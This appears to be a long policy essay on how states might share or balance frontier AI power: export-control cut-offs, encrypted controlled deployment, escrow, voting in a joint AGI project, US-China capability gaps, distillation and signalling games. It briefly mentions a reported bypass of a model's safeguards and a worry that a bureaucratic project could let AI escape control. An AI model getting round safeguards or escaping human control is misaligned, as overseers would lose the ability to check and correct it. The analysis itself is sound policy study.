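Using the leader's best model could make another state stronger, but that state could easily lose access if the model stays on the leader's servers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts how, on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

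The government said someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help with cyberattacks, but Anthropic considered the problem minor. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to apply export controls to models and access to them. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Leicht observes in *The Moonshot* (2026) that America's allies lost access as a side effect of a domestic dispute.

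The policy institute Chatham House advises countries to offer AI companies specialised capabilities in return for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power. A company that signs such a contract cannot promise that its government will let it deliver.

Aarne and Petrie describe a firmer arrangement called controlled deployment. The leader would send a copy of its model to run on the trailing state's own chips, which would have the guarantee processor and tamper-proof enclosure from their hardware proposal. The leader could encrypt the weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that only those processors could unlock them. The processors would prevent anyone from extracting the weights or removing the model's safeguards, and a chip would disable itself if someone tried to open it. The trailing state could use the model in private, and the leader could not take it back.

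The chips would have to be extremely secure. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors examine perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If someone had slipped 1,000 compromised chips into production, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. But a thief might need only one compromised chip to extract a model, and the inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of finding it. Sampling is therefore much better at catching a state that wants to train a secret model on many chips than one that wants to steal a finished model. The trailing state would worry about hidden weaknesses too. Each side could supply its own processor for every device, and the device would lock itself if the two processors disagreed.

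Controlled deployment would give both states equally good models, but the state with more chips could run more copies. The trailing state would not learn how to build the next model, though the leader might still fear that its rival would use the shared model to overtake it.

### Sharing before deployment

A leader could use each new model privately for months before sharing it. To prevent this, the states could agree that neither side may deploy a model until the other has it. The leader's own chips could enforce the rule by running a model only with proof of delivery. Aarne and Petrie think this would be hard without a trusted third party that acts like an escrow agent.

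It is hard to decide who should supply the proof that the leader has shared its model. If the leader does, it can send a weaker model and claim it shared the real one. If the trailing state has to send a receipt, it can take the model and withhold the receipt, which would stop the leader from using its own invention. The trailing state's chips could issue receipts automatically, but that state could disconnect them as soon as the model arrived. A third party could avoid both problems by receiving the model, checking that it was the one the leader meant to use, and releasing it to both sides at the same time.

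A neutral country might take this role. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for research proposals, suggests that middle powers could verify agreements as neutral parties. But the country would have to guard one of the most valuable files in the world, and both states would have to trust its security as well as its honesty. Aarne and Petrie think states are more likely to enforce sharing by other means, and that the leader might charge a market price for access.

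The rule would also have to define deployment. A new model could help its owner most by doing AI research inside the laboratory, before any customer sees it. A rule that covered only public release would therefore do little to stop the leader from pulling further ahead.

### Shares in the leading companies

Foreign states could instead buy part of the companies that build AI. Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Open Global Investment model, one or more companies would develop human-level AI, and investors and governments around the world could buy their shares. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell. China could invest too, perhaps up to a 20% limit for any one country. The companies could put some data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the host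 broke its promises.

Bostrom's main argument is that laws and institutions that protect shareholders already exist, whereas an international AI agency would have to invent its rules, possibly in a hurry. Wide ownership would also give powerful people in many countries a personal reason to defend the arrangement. It would let more people take part than a national American project, which would leave out about 96% of the world's population.

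Owning shares is different from having control, however. Bostrom suggests that shares could carry different numbers of votes, for example 1, 10 or 1,000. Suppose ordinary investors owned 90% of the shares, with one vote per share, and a few key parties owned the other 10%, with 1,000 votes per share. The ordinary investors would receive 90% of the profits but cast less than 1% of the votes.

Shareholders also cannot overrule the host government. A foreign fund that owned a fifth of Anthropic could not have cancelled the Commerce Department's order in June. Bostrom accepts that the host might restrict the best AI to its own citizens, and that rivals might continue their own projects even as large shareholders. He hopes that a stake in the leading company would make them hurry somewhat less. For the trailing state, shared ownership is closer to benefit sharing than to a balance of power, because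 it brings dividends but does not make the state any harder to defeat.

### A veto over computing power

The trailing state could also have a way to shut down the leader's AI. In the simplest version that Aarne and Petrie describe, each bloc of states could disable much of the other's computing power, for example by not renewing the operating licences for its AI chips.

Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use this power to withhold licences regularly. They want it to give the trailing state leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology, and compare it to a less explosive version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that withheld licences would not have to attack anything, and could restore them once the two sides reached an agreement.

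In the four-period example, a veto can prevent war even if it is never used. Without the veto, the trailing state can get only 0.2 by fighting in the second period, so it has little to bargain with. If withholding licences would bring its chance of winning a war back to 0.5, fighting in the second period would be worth 1.4, and the leader would have to offer at least that much over the last three periods. If the trailing state also got slightly more than half of the first prize, it would do better than the 1.9 it could get by attacking at once.

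The veto is less useful if the leader's AI has already designed weapons that work without the chips. If withholding licences raised the trailing state's chance of winning only to 0.2, fighting in the second period would be worth 0.5. Even the whole first prize would not then prevent an attack in the first period.

The states would also have to agree on how long each licence lasted. With monthly licences, a leader working at ten times today's pace could make as much as ten months' progress after its rival stopped renewing them. Daily licences would shorten this period, but a technical fault could then quickly shut down hospitals and banks that relied on the chips. A veto that covered only the most advanced training runs would spare ordinary services, but Aarne and Petrie think it would be harder to implement.

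If the United States and China each controlled the other's licences, the mutual veto would directly balance their power. For the same reason, Washington would find it hard to accept. As the leader, the United States would have more computing power to lose, and China could threaten to withhold licences over Taiwan or trade as easily as over AI.

### One project for several states

The most ambitious proposal is for states to build advanced AI together and stop building it separately. A new institution would take over decisions that companies and national governments make today, including who may use the most powerful systems. The United States proposed something similar for nuclear energy in 1946, in the Baruch Plan.

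Finke thinks a global project would require perhaps unprecedented coordination and could become powerful compared with any single member. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, raises the possibility that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a de facto world government after a large enough intelligence explosion. Forethought defines AGI as a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. If a project became that powerful, its voting rules and security arrangements would matter more than the balance between national armies.

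### The Intelsat precedent

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) proposes modelling such a project on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. According to the paper, the United States could have built the network alone in the early 1960s, but its aims were easier to achieve with partners. It wanted to win a quick victory in the space race, gain influence in developing countries and prevent the telephone company AT&T from owning a monopoly that served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to work with other countries on the network, and in 1964 the United States signed an interim agreement with European states, Canada, Japan and Australia.

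Each country's share of the votes depended on how much it was likely to use the network. The United States started with 60.1%, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5% as new members joined, so no decision could pass without it. For 14 kinds of important decision, it also needed another 12.5% from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so it needed some European votes. If the members did not agree within 60 days, the extra requirement for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, fell to 8.5%, and the United States could go ahead with those three countries and no Europeans.

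Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. That year its members began negotiating a permanent agreement, as the interim one required. The new terms, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%, transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself, and included a procedure for setting up separate systems. Intelsat later faced competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and became a private company in 2001.

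The United States therefore gave up its majority, as it had expected to. But in 1964 all parties thought its technological lead would shrink, so the Europeans could expect a stronger bargaining position later. Forethought notes that the United States may be less willing to make such a trade if its dominance in AI is going to grow. Its partners would then be weaker at the second negotiation than at the first, and a promise to renegotiate would have the same commitment problem as any other promise from a rising state. AI would also matter more to the military than Intelsat did, because armed forces had their own classified satellites.

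Intelsat did not balance the United States against its main rival either. The United States kept the talks out of the United Nations partly because it feared the Soviet Union would delay them. The Soviet Union launched its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it remained small.

### Forethought's design

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) sets out an "Intelsat for AGI" as a tentative best guess. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and eventually superintelligence.

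The United States would receive 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries that followed the project's rules. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but companies would not get votes.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would include which company to hire, what limits to put on the AI's goals, when to deploy a model, and whether to release its weights. These would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, the United States would need the support of at least five others, and any four founders could block a major decision. Forethought argues that giving other countries influence over only a few decisions would make the project easier to agree on and less bureaucratic.

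The requirement for founders' consent may matter more than the share of votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares did not count towards the total, the United States would have at least 52 of the remaining 77 votes, slightly more than two-thirds. It could then win the vote on a major decision alone, and the other founders could stop it only by withholding their consent.

Members would agree not to train models with more than 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project without its approval. They would also accept oversight to check that any model it approved could not meaningfully automate AI research. This limit is a thousand times the cap in the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted. The project would train much larger models, using perhaps three or ten times as much compute as developers otherwise would. Forethought wants the project to be far enough ahead that it could slow down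 at dangerous moments.

Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, and the rest in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres, in case the United States tried to seize them after creating AGI. If the technology allowed, the project would also encrypt its models and divide the parts among the founders, so that unlocking a model would require two-thirds of them (six countries) to agree. The United States would probably want to change this rule because, as written, the six would not have to include it, even though no vote could pass without it.

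These protections would have to work against the American government on its own soil. A kill switch would also come too late if someone had already copied an unlocked model to computers outside the project. The draft treaty calls for permanent arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The allies might therefore have to renegotiate just when the United States had the most to gain from breaking away.

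### Whom a joint project would balance

Forethought's project would constrain the United States mainly to benefit US allies. China could join, and Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely. But Forethought assumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder, so China would have no kill switch and no part of the encrypted models.

China would have little voting power. Even if it bought the entire 23% of equity available and every country with a claim on the reserved 10% voted with it, they would have 33% of the vote. The founders would have 67%, just enough for a two-thirds majority. If China bought no shares but followed the rules, it would be entitled to part of the reserved 10%. Half of that reserve would go to countries equally and half in proportion to population. With about 17% of the world's people, China would get about 0.9% of the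 project's equity.

China would also receive limited access to models, the right to trade in AI products, and a commitment that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. In return, it would have to give up training the most advanced models. A country that refused would lose access to AI-related trade. The project would widen the gap in power by combining the resources of several rich countries.

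The allies' role could make the guarantee somewhat more believable. The project's rules would bar the American president from deploying a new model against China unless at least five other founders agreed. But all of them are close partners of the United States, and a Chinese government might not expect them to refuse in a serious crisis.

A project run by the United Nations would have more legitimacy and a better chance of including China. Forethought considers it less feasible, since it would require more concessions to authoritarian countries and could stall in the Security Council, but admits that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. The United States and China could also set up a project with equal votes. This would balance power between them much better, but the leader would have to give its main rival a veto over its most important technology.

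### Reasons to join and to refuse

The project Forethought proposes would benefit the United States by sharing the cost, attracting foreign researchers who might otherwise refuse to help one country dominate the world, and securing the supply of chips. America's partners in the project could also make it harder for an American leader to use AGI to become a dictator.

Allies could also put pressure on Washington. The Netherlands could stop supplying the machines that make advanced chips, or sell them to China. Other countries could close their markets to American AI or start their own project. Forethought thinks governments might take these steps if they believed an intelligence explosion was near and feared losing all their power. If American leaders expected AI to be only as important as electricity or the internet, sharing costs would be a stronger reason to join.

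The savings might not be very large, however. Because 10% of the equity would go to countries that had not paid for it, the United States would pay about 58% of the cost for 52% of the returns, if all investors paid the same price for their shares. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* reports that five American technology companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. If its companies can raise that much money, the United States may not need partners to pay for AI.

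The strongest reason to refuse is that the United States would lose the freedom to act alone with a technology that might decide wars. Involving more governments would also slow decisions and give spies more places to steal the models from. Forethought itself worries that bureaucracy could let a competitor catch up, or cause the project to make mistakes that let AI escape control.

The government could start smaller. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led partnership between allied governments and companies, modelled on the Joint Strike Fighter, a military aircraft that one lead contractor builds with subcontractors in partner countries. A pilot project would try to buy the next generation of AI chips, and could later absorb the remaining advanced projects. Starting small would let the United States test cooperation before giving up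 much control, but it would do even less to reassure China.

American leadership of this kind has drawn some political interest. At the G7 summit in June 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to protect against AI risks, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one.

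### Coalitions of middle powers

Countries other than the United States and China could also build advanced AI together. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. It argues that mid-sized economies could build competitive models if they combined their chips, data and researchers. They could also concentrate on reliable AI for industries that need to control the systems they use, and on methods that don't require the leaders' scale.

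Leicht roughly estimates that a coalition of the European Union, Canada and Australia might need to spend $500 billion over four years to reach the frontier, including $275–300 billion for about three million advanced chips and the data centres to hold them. If all went well, it might deploy a frontier model about two years after starting. The spending would average $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the five American companies expect to spend in 2026, although the coalition would not have to serve billions of customers at first.

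The coalition would still need American chips. Leicht suggests that it could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials if Washington stopped the sales. The United States could respond by offering individual members investment or better access to its models, so he wants members to commit most of their resources irreversibly. He doubts that any of this will happen, because governments would have to risk enormous sums on a technology whose future is uncertain. Governments have so far taken far more modest steps. In February 2026 Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance to strengthen cooperation among trusted partners, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026).

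A successful middle-power project would protect its members from an American cut-off, but it would not necessarily make the rivalry between the United States and China more stable. It could add another competitor to the race and another party that would have to agree to any limit on AI.

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* recommends that middle powers form a coalition to deter anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. It calls the alternative a "Vassal's Wager", in which a country allies with a superpower and hopes that the superpower will respect its sovereignty after gaining a decisive advantage. The coalition would have to make its threats believable to the United States and China, which are both nuclear powers.

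Middle powers might get more from their leverage by using it to negotiate with the United States. Forethought recommends that allies form a coalition before approaching Washington, much as European countries did in the Intelsat talks. The allies may have to act soon, because their control over chipmaking will matter less if the United States develops its own supply chain or already has enough chips to build AGI. Leicht also warns that a coalition cannot use this leverage to secure access to American models if it is using it to protect its own project.

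## Would an AI lead be decisive, and how long would it last?

Every arrangement described so far requires someone to give something up, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much power an AI lead would bring and how long it would last. In the four-period example, a small shift in power needs no guarantee, but if the shift is large and permanent, an even split holds only if the leader puts more than one period's prize in escrow.

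### How far behind China is

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, and every model at the frontier in that time has been American. Epoch measures the gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions and tasks) into one score.

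The method comes from exam scoring. It uses the record of which models solved which tasks to estimate both how able each model is and how hard each task is. In the simple version that CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses, a model has even odds of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and each extra 200 points of ability triples the odds. CAISI gave the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, so CAISI put the gap at eight months.

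DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap closer to two months. The two sets of results differ mainly in the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a software test that CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI is part of the leading state's government, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and a developer cannot train a model for questions it has never seen.

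News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the Chinese state newspaper China Daily put it at about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Nobody can convert these percentages directly into months, and near the top of a scale a small difference in score can mean a large difference in ability. Only six points separate the two models on GPQA-Diamond, but V4 Pro gets two and a half times as many questions wrong.

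In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced a model called Kimi K3. Until then, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, compared the model's standing on Epoch's index with its standing on a popular index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The British and American government institutes UK AISI and CAISI tested the model's skill at cyberattacks and found it significantly below that of the newest leading models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports the scores.

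| Measure | Result for Kimi K3 or its successors |
|---|---|
| Time since American models reached its score on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Time since American models reached its score on Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Time for a Chinese model to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, counted from that model's release, if trends hold | 11 months |
| Overall score for cyberattack ability | 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top American models |

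The Artificial Analysis index gave 58% of its weight to agentic tasks and short coding problems, and coding is one of Kimi K3's strengths. In late October the company changed its tests, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more private questions. By early December the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked twelfth and scored 47 against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to the Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (2026) in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"). The same model had ranked fourth under the old tests. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimated that the gap could be as long as nine months.

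Much of the swing between July and December therefore came from a change in the tests. So far the lead has persisted without widening dramatically. The estimates based on Epoch's and CAISI's methods put China roughly four to eight months behind in the first seven months of 2026, and a nine-month gap would still be well inside the range since 2023.

### What a gap in months leaves out

These estimates are rough even for released models. The analyst puts Kimi K3 between 153.9 and 158.2 on Epoch's index, and at its recent rate OpenAI takes more than three months to gain the 4.3 points that separate those two scores.

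Estimates of the gap also describe the past. A seven-month gap means that American models were at China's present level seven months ago, but a negotiator needs to know how long China will take to reach America's present level. On scaling01's figures, Anthropic gains 18.1 points a year even without Mythos Preview, and Moonshot gains 13.8. If both rates held, Anthropic's lead would grow by 4.3 points a year, and the time Moonshot needed to reach Anthropic's latest level would grow by almost four months each year.

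Outsiders can test only the models they can access. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview six weeks before the company launched it. The same analyst suspects that American companies were holding back their most capable models in the summer of 2026 because the law on releasing them was unclear. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but the trailing state has more to fear from a hidden model, because it could widen the lead before outsiders see it.

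A score also doesn't measure how many copies of a model a state can run. The Paris Peace Forum estimates that the United States has about five times as much AI computing power as China. China makes up a little of that gap through efficiency. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, although prices are only a loose guide to how many chips a model needs.

The largest omission is military. No public benchmark measures whether a model helps a navy find submarines. Tests of cyberattack ability come closest, and there the gap had been narrowing before Kimi K3. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that China's GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for cyberattacks, was four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old American model on narrow tasks but only a seven-month-old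 one on longer simulated operations, which are probably closer to what a military would want.

### How a follower catches up

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can use the model. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. But Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights in late July, and Chris McGuire's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) calls it the best open-weight model. American companies keep their strongest models closed. Open weights therefore spread Chinese work to third countries more than they spread American work to China, and they help middle powers more than the trailing state.

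Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. A state that steals the leader's best model immediately has an equally good one, but it falls behind again when the leader builds the next. To keep up, it would have to keep stealing models or also learn the methods used to build them.

A follower can distill a stronger model without breaking into its developer's systems. It asks the stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. It can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's work. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown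 rivals* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of the technique. An earlier Reuters review, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found military researchers using the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though both American companies forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique in talks in July. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

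Chinese companies had been improving faster than American ones on the old Artificial Analysis index since the autumn of 2025, but the public evidence does not settle why. Distillation could explain it, but so could training for well-known tests or the ordinary advantage of following a path that others have already found. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at cyberattacks than at coding. That would make sense if American models usually refused to write attacks, since there would be few answers to copy.

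American companies are now trying to stop distillation, which offers a partial test of its importance. If it was the main cause of Chinese progress, that progress should slow over the next few releases. The scores since October may show a slowdown, but they come from the new tests, and 祁 thinks AI's growing role in American AI research may be a more important cause of it. Distillation also works only on models that outsiders can use, so a leader that kept its best system inside the laboratory would cut off this route when its lead mattered most.

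### The case for a decisive lead

At today's pace, a seven-month lead would not let one great power dominate another, but people who expect a decisive lead generally expect progress to speed up once AI does the research. Rendall and colleagues cite William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half of whom gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. At ten times today's pace, a seven-month lead would equal nearly six years of progress at the current rate, in weapons as well as in software.

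Economic growth could add to this. Suppose two equal economies follow the same growth path, one seven months behind the other. If they double every year, the leader's economy will be 50% larger than its rival's. If they double every three months, it will be five times as large. The follower closes the gap once the leader's growth slows, but a few months with five times the resources might be enough to make the advantage permanent.

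To be secure from a nuclear-armed rival, the leader would also have to neutralise the rival's deterrent. AI might help it find and destroy missile submarines and mobile launchers, which are protected mostly by being hard to find. AI might also help it design a missile defence that lets nothing through. Some uses of AI might avoid the deterrent altogether; Patell and Guest mention devastating cyberattacks and expertly designed influence operations. A government can credibly threaten nuclear war over an invasion, but much less credibly over a campaign that slowly turns its own officials and citizens against it.

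Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, go further and compare a superintelligence's powers to the powers people have traditionally attributed to gods. On this view, people trying to work out whether it could disarm a nuclear state are like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The argument is a good reason not to rule out the possibility, but it doesn't show that it is likely, and a government could use the same reasoning to justify fearing almost anything.

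### The case that deterrence would survive

A disarming strike has to work almost perfectly the first time. Suppose the trailing state has 300 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 95% of them, leaving 15. If the leader's defences have a 90% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others, the chance of stopping all 15 is only 21%. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 15, the defences would need a 99.3% chance of stopping each one. Real failures would be correlated, because a decoy that fooled one interceptor could fool them all. The leader also could not test the whole plan beforehand against a rival that was trying to defeat it.

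According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon argues in the 2025 collection from RAND and Perry World House that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures a trailing state could use against attempts to find its weapons or block its missiles. The trailing state can use AI too, and Rendall and colleagues note that AI might in some respects make nuclear weapons more likely to survive an attack. The trailing state's AI does not have to be as good as the leader's for this, because it has to keep only a few weapons safe, while the leader has to find nearly all of them.

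Patell and Guest doubt that an AI lead would give a decisive advantage, and cite Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani (2025) among other sceptics. The leader would have to find its rival's submarines and mobile launchers in the same few hours, destroy them before anyone gave the order to fire, and intercept whatever was left. Success at one of these tasks does not make up for failure at another. Better software might solve the problem of finding the weapons, but the leader would still have to build sensors and interceptors in large numbers, probably in view of its rival's satellites.

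Zachary Burdette and his co-authors at RAND doubt that even a frightened state would start a war. Patell and Guest place them at the low end of estimates and Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. Rendall and colleagues, citing Burdette and Demelash, say it is hard to imagine either superpower going to war with the other to stop it from training a model, which looks harmless from outside.

The sceptics have the better argument about whether an AI lead could disarm a nuclear state. Their case is weaker for states without nuclear weapons, and for subversion that never gives the victim a moment to retaliate. It also depends on the trailing state sharing their confidence.

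### Acting on a feared advantage

In the earlier example, the trailing state attacked only if it put the chance of subjugation above 25%. For subjugation to happen, AI must be able to bring a decisive advantage, the leader must get that advantage, and the leader must use it to subjugate others. If the trailing state gives each of these a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the overall chance is 12.5% and it waits. If it raises each estimate to 70%, the overall chance is about 34% and it attacks, even if the new estimates are wrong.

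Rendall and colleagues add that unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. A government might disperse its missiles or let junior commanders fire them, and its rival could mistake these precautions for preparations to attack. Unjustified confidence is also dangerous, because a state whose systems a rival has secretly penetrated might enter a confrontation without knowing how weak it was.

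Beliefs about who will be ahead also shape what each side asks for. Finke's plan for a temporary limit assumes the seven-month gap, but he notes that the signatories' incentives may depend sensitively on the gap's size. As of July 2026, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 if trends on the Artificial Analysis index continued, but would never catch up if trends on Epoch's index did. A Chinese official who believed the first forecast and an American official who believed the second would both have had reason to reject a freeze and wait, so the two governments could turn down the same agreement because they trusted different indexes.

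### What would change each side's mind

The sceptics' case would be weaker if the gap on an unchanged set of tests kept growing through several rounds of releases, particularly if Chinese companies still had access to American models. It would also be weaker if AI began to produce working military hardware within months of a design, because slow production is one of their main reasons for expecting a lead to fade. Exercises in which one navy continuously tracked another's submarines, or interceptors that reliably beat realistic decoys, would be stronger evidence than any benchmark.

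A decisive lead would seem less likely if AI took over most research at the leading companies but progress did not speed up, if Chinese models kept pace after their developers lost access to American ones, or if armed forces with much better AI won no more of their exercises than before.

Governments can observe some of this from outside, including test scores and the building of interceptors, but it would be harder to tell whether the leader could track its rival's submarines. A leader that could would try to keep this secret, because the rival would otherwise change how it hid them, and a leader that couldn't would have difficulty proving it. The trailing state would therefore have to decide how much to fear the leader without the most important evidence.

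## Can the trailing state believe the leader's promise?

The trailing state also has to judge what the leader will want to do with its strength. A leader that plans to dominate its rival has at least as much reason to promise restraint as one that doesn't, so the promise is poor evidence. But the trailing state can watch what the leader gives up, or puts at risk, to back the promise. Patell and Guest work out in appendices which sacrifices ought to persuade a rival, using games adapted from the work of Fearon and Powell.

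### Two kinds of leader

In their game, the leader is either restrained or aggressive, and the trailing state does not know which. A restrained leader would gain nothing by dominating its rival, while an aggressive one would gain V_D. The leader first sends a signal at cost m. The trailing state sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If it attacks, the game ends. If it does not, the leader acquires a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

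Peace counts as zero for both states. Each state loses c in a preventive war, and the trailing state loses V_B, which is more than c, if the leader dominates it. Suppose that c is 20, V_B is 100, and an aggressive leader would gain 60 from domination.

Without a signal, the trailing state compares a certain loss of 20 with a possible loss of 100. It attacks if it thinks the leader is more than 20% likely to be aggressive. (The threshold in the earlier example was 25% because subjugation there was only four times as bad as war.) Both kinds of leader want to avoid the attack, so both will try to look restrained.

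### Costs the leader pays whatever it does

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) sorts signals by whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and by whether that cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. The sender bears a sunk cost now and can't recover it, as with burning money. Installment costs fall due later but are just as unavoidable, like the yearly expense of running a base abroad. Tying hands carries a cost only if the sender breaks its word, and the usual example is the damage to a government's reputation when it goes back on a public promise.

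A reducible cost is one the sender incurs now but can recover through its later conduct. Quek's example is a state that builds bomb shelters to make its threat of war more believable. The shelters are expensive, but they save lives if the state carries out the threat. Patell and Guest apply the idea to promises of restraint, where the leader recovers the cost by keeping its promise, as it would with assets in escrow.

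The table shows what an aggressive leader ends up with in their game if each kind of cost is set at 70.

| Kind of cost | The rival attacks | The leader dominates | The leader keeps its promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | −90 | −10 | −70 |
| Installment | −20 | −10 | −70 |
| Tying hands | −20 | −10 | 0 |
| Reducible | −90 | −10 | 0 |

With a sunk or installment cost, the leader loses the 70 whether it dominates or not, so dominating still leaves it 60 better off.

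The trailing state can't tell from these costs what kind of leader it faces, either. Costs can help distinguish threats from bluffs, because a state determined to fight will often pay more to be believed than one that is bluffing. But when the leader promises restraint, an aggressive leader will pay more than a restrained one. A restrained leader will pay up to 20, since beyond that it would do better to accept the war. An aggressive leader will pay up to 80, because it avoids losing 20 in a war and later gains 60. It can therefore match any payment a restrained leader would make. A payment of 50 should alarm the trailing state, since only an aggressive leader would make it.

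Destroying weapons costs the leader money, but it also makes domination harder if the leader would need those weapons to dominate anyone. Patell and Guest also suggest that voters might punish a broken promise more harshly if the government had spent a lot to make it.

### A penalty as large as the prize

A penalty for breaking a promise can make the promise credible. An aggressive leader that keeps its promise gets zero, while one that breaks it gets the gain from dominance minus the penalty, V_D − m. The leader will therefore keep its promise if m ≥ V_D. In the example, the penalty must be at least 60.

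If the penalty is that large, both kinds of leader make the promise and keep it. They make it because the trailing state would attack a leader that refused. The trailing state can see that neither kind would gain by breaking the promise, so it doesn't attack, even though it still doesn't know which kind it faces.

At least in the game, a leader that expects to keep its word loses nothing by accepting an enormous penalty for breaking it. Reducible costs carry an extra risk, because if the rival attacks anyway, the leader loses its deposit as well as having to fight the war (see the table). The leader therefore needs some confidence that the deposit will persuade its rival.

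The leader agrees today to a penalty for breaking its promise, but the prize for breaking it appears only once the leader is much stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. Suppose the leader deposits assets worth 70, which it would lose by breaking the promise, and stands to gain 60 if it does. If AI then makes the leader so rich that losing the same assets would feel like losing only 35, the penalty no longer outweighs the gain.

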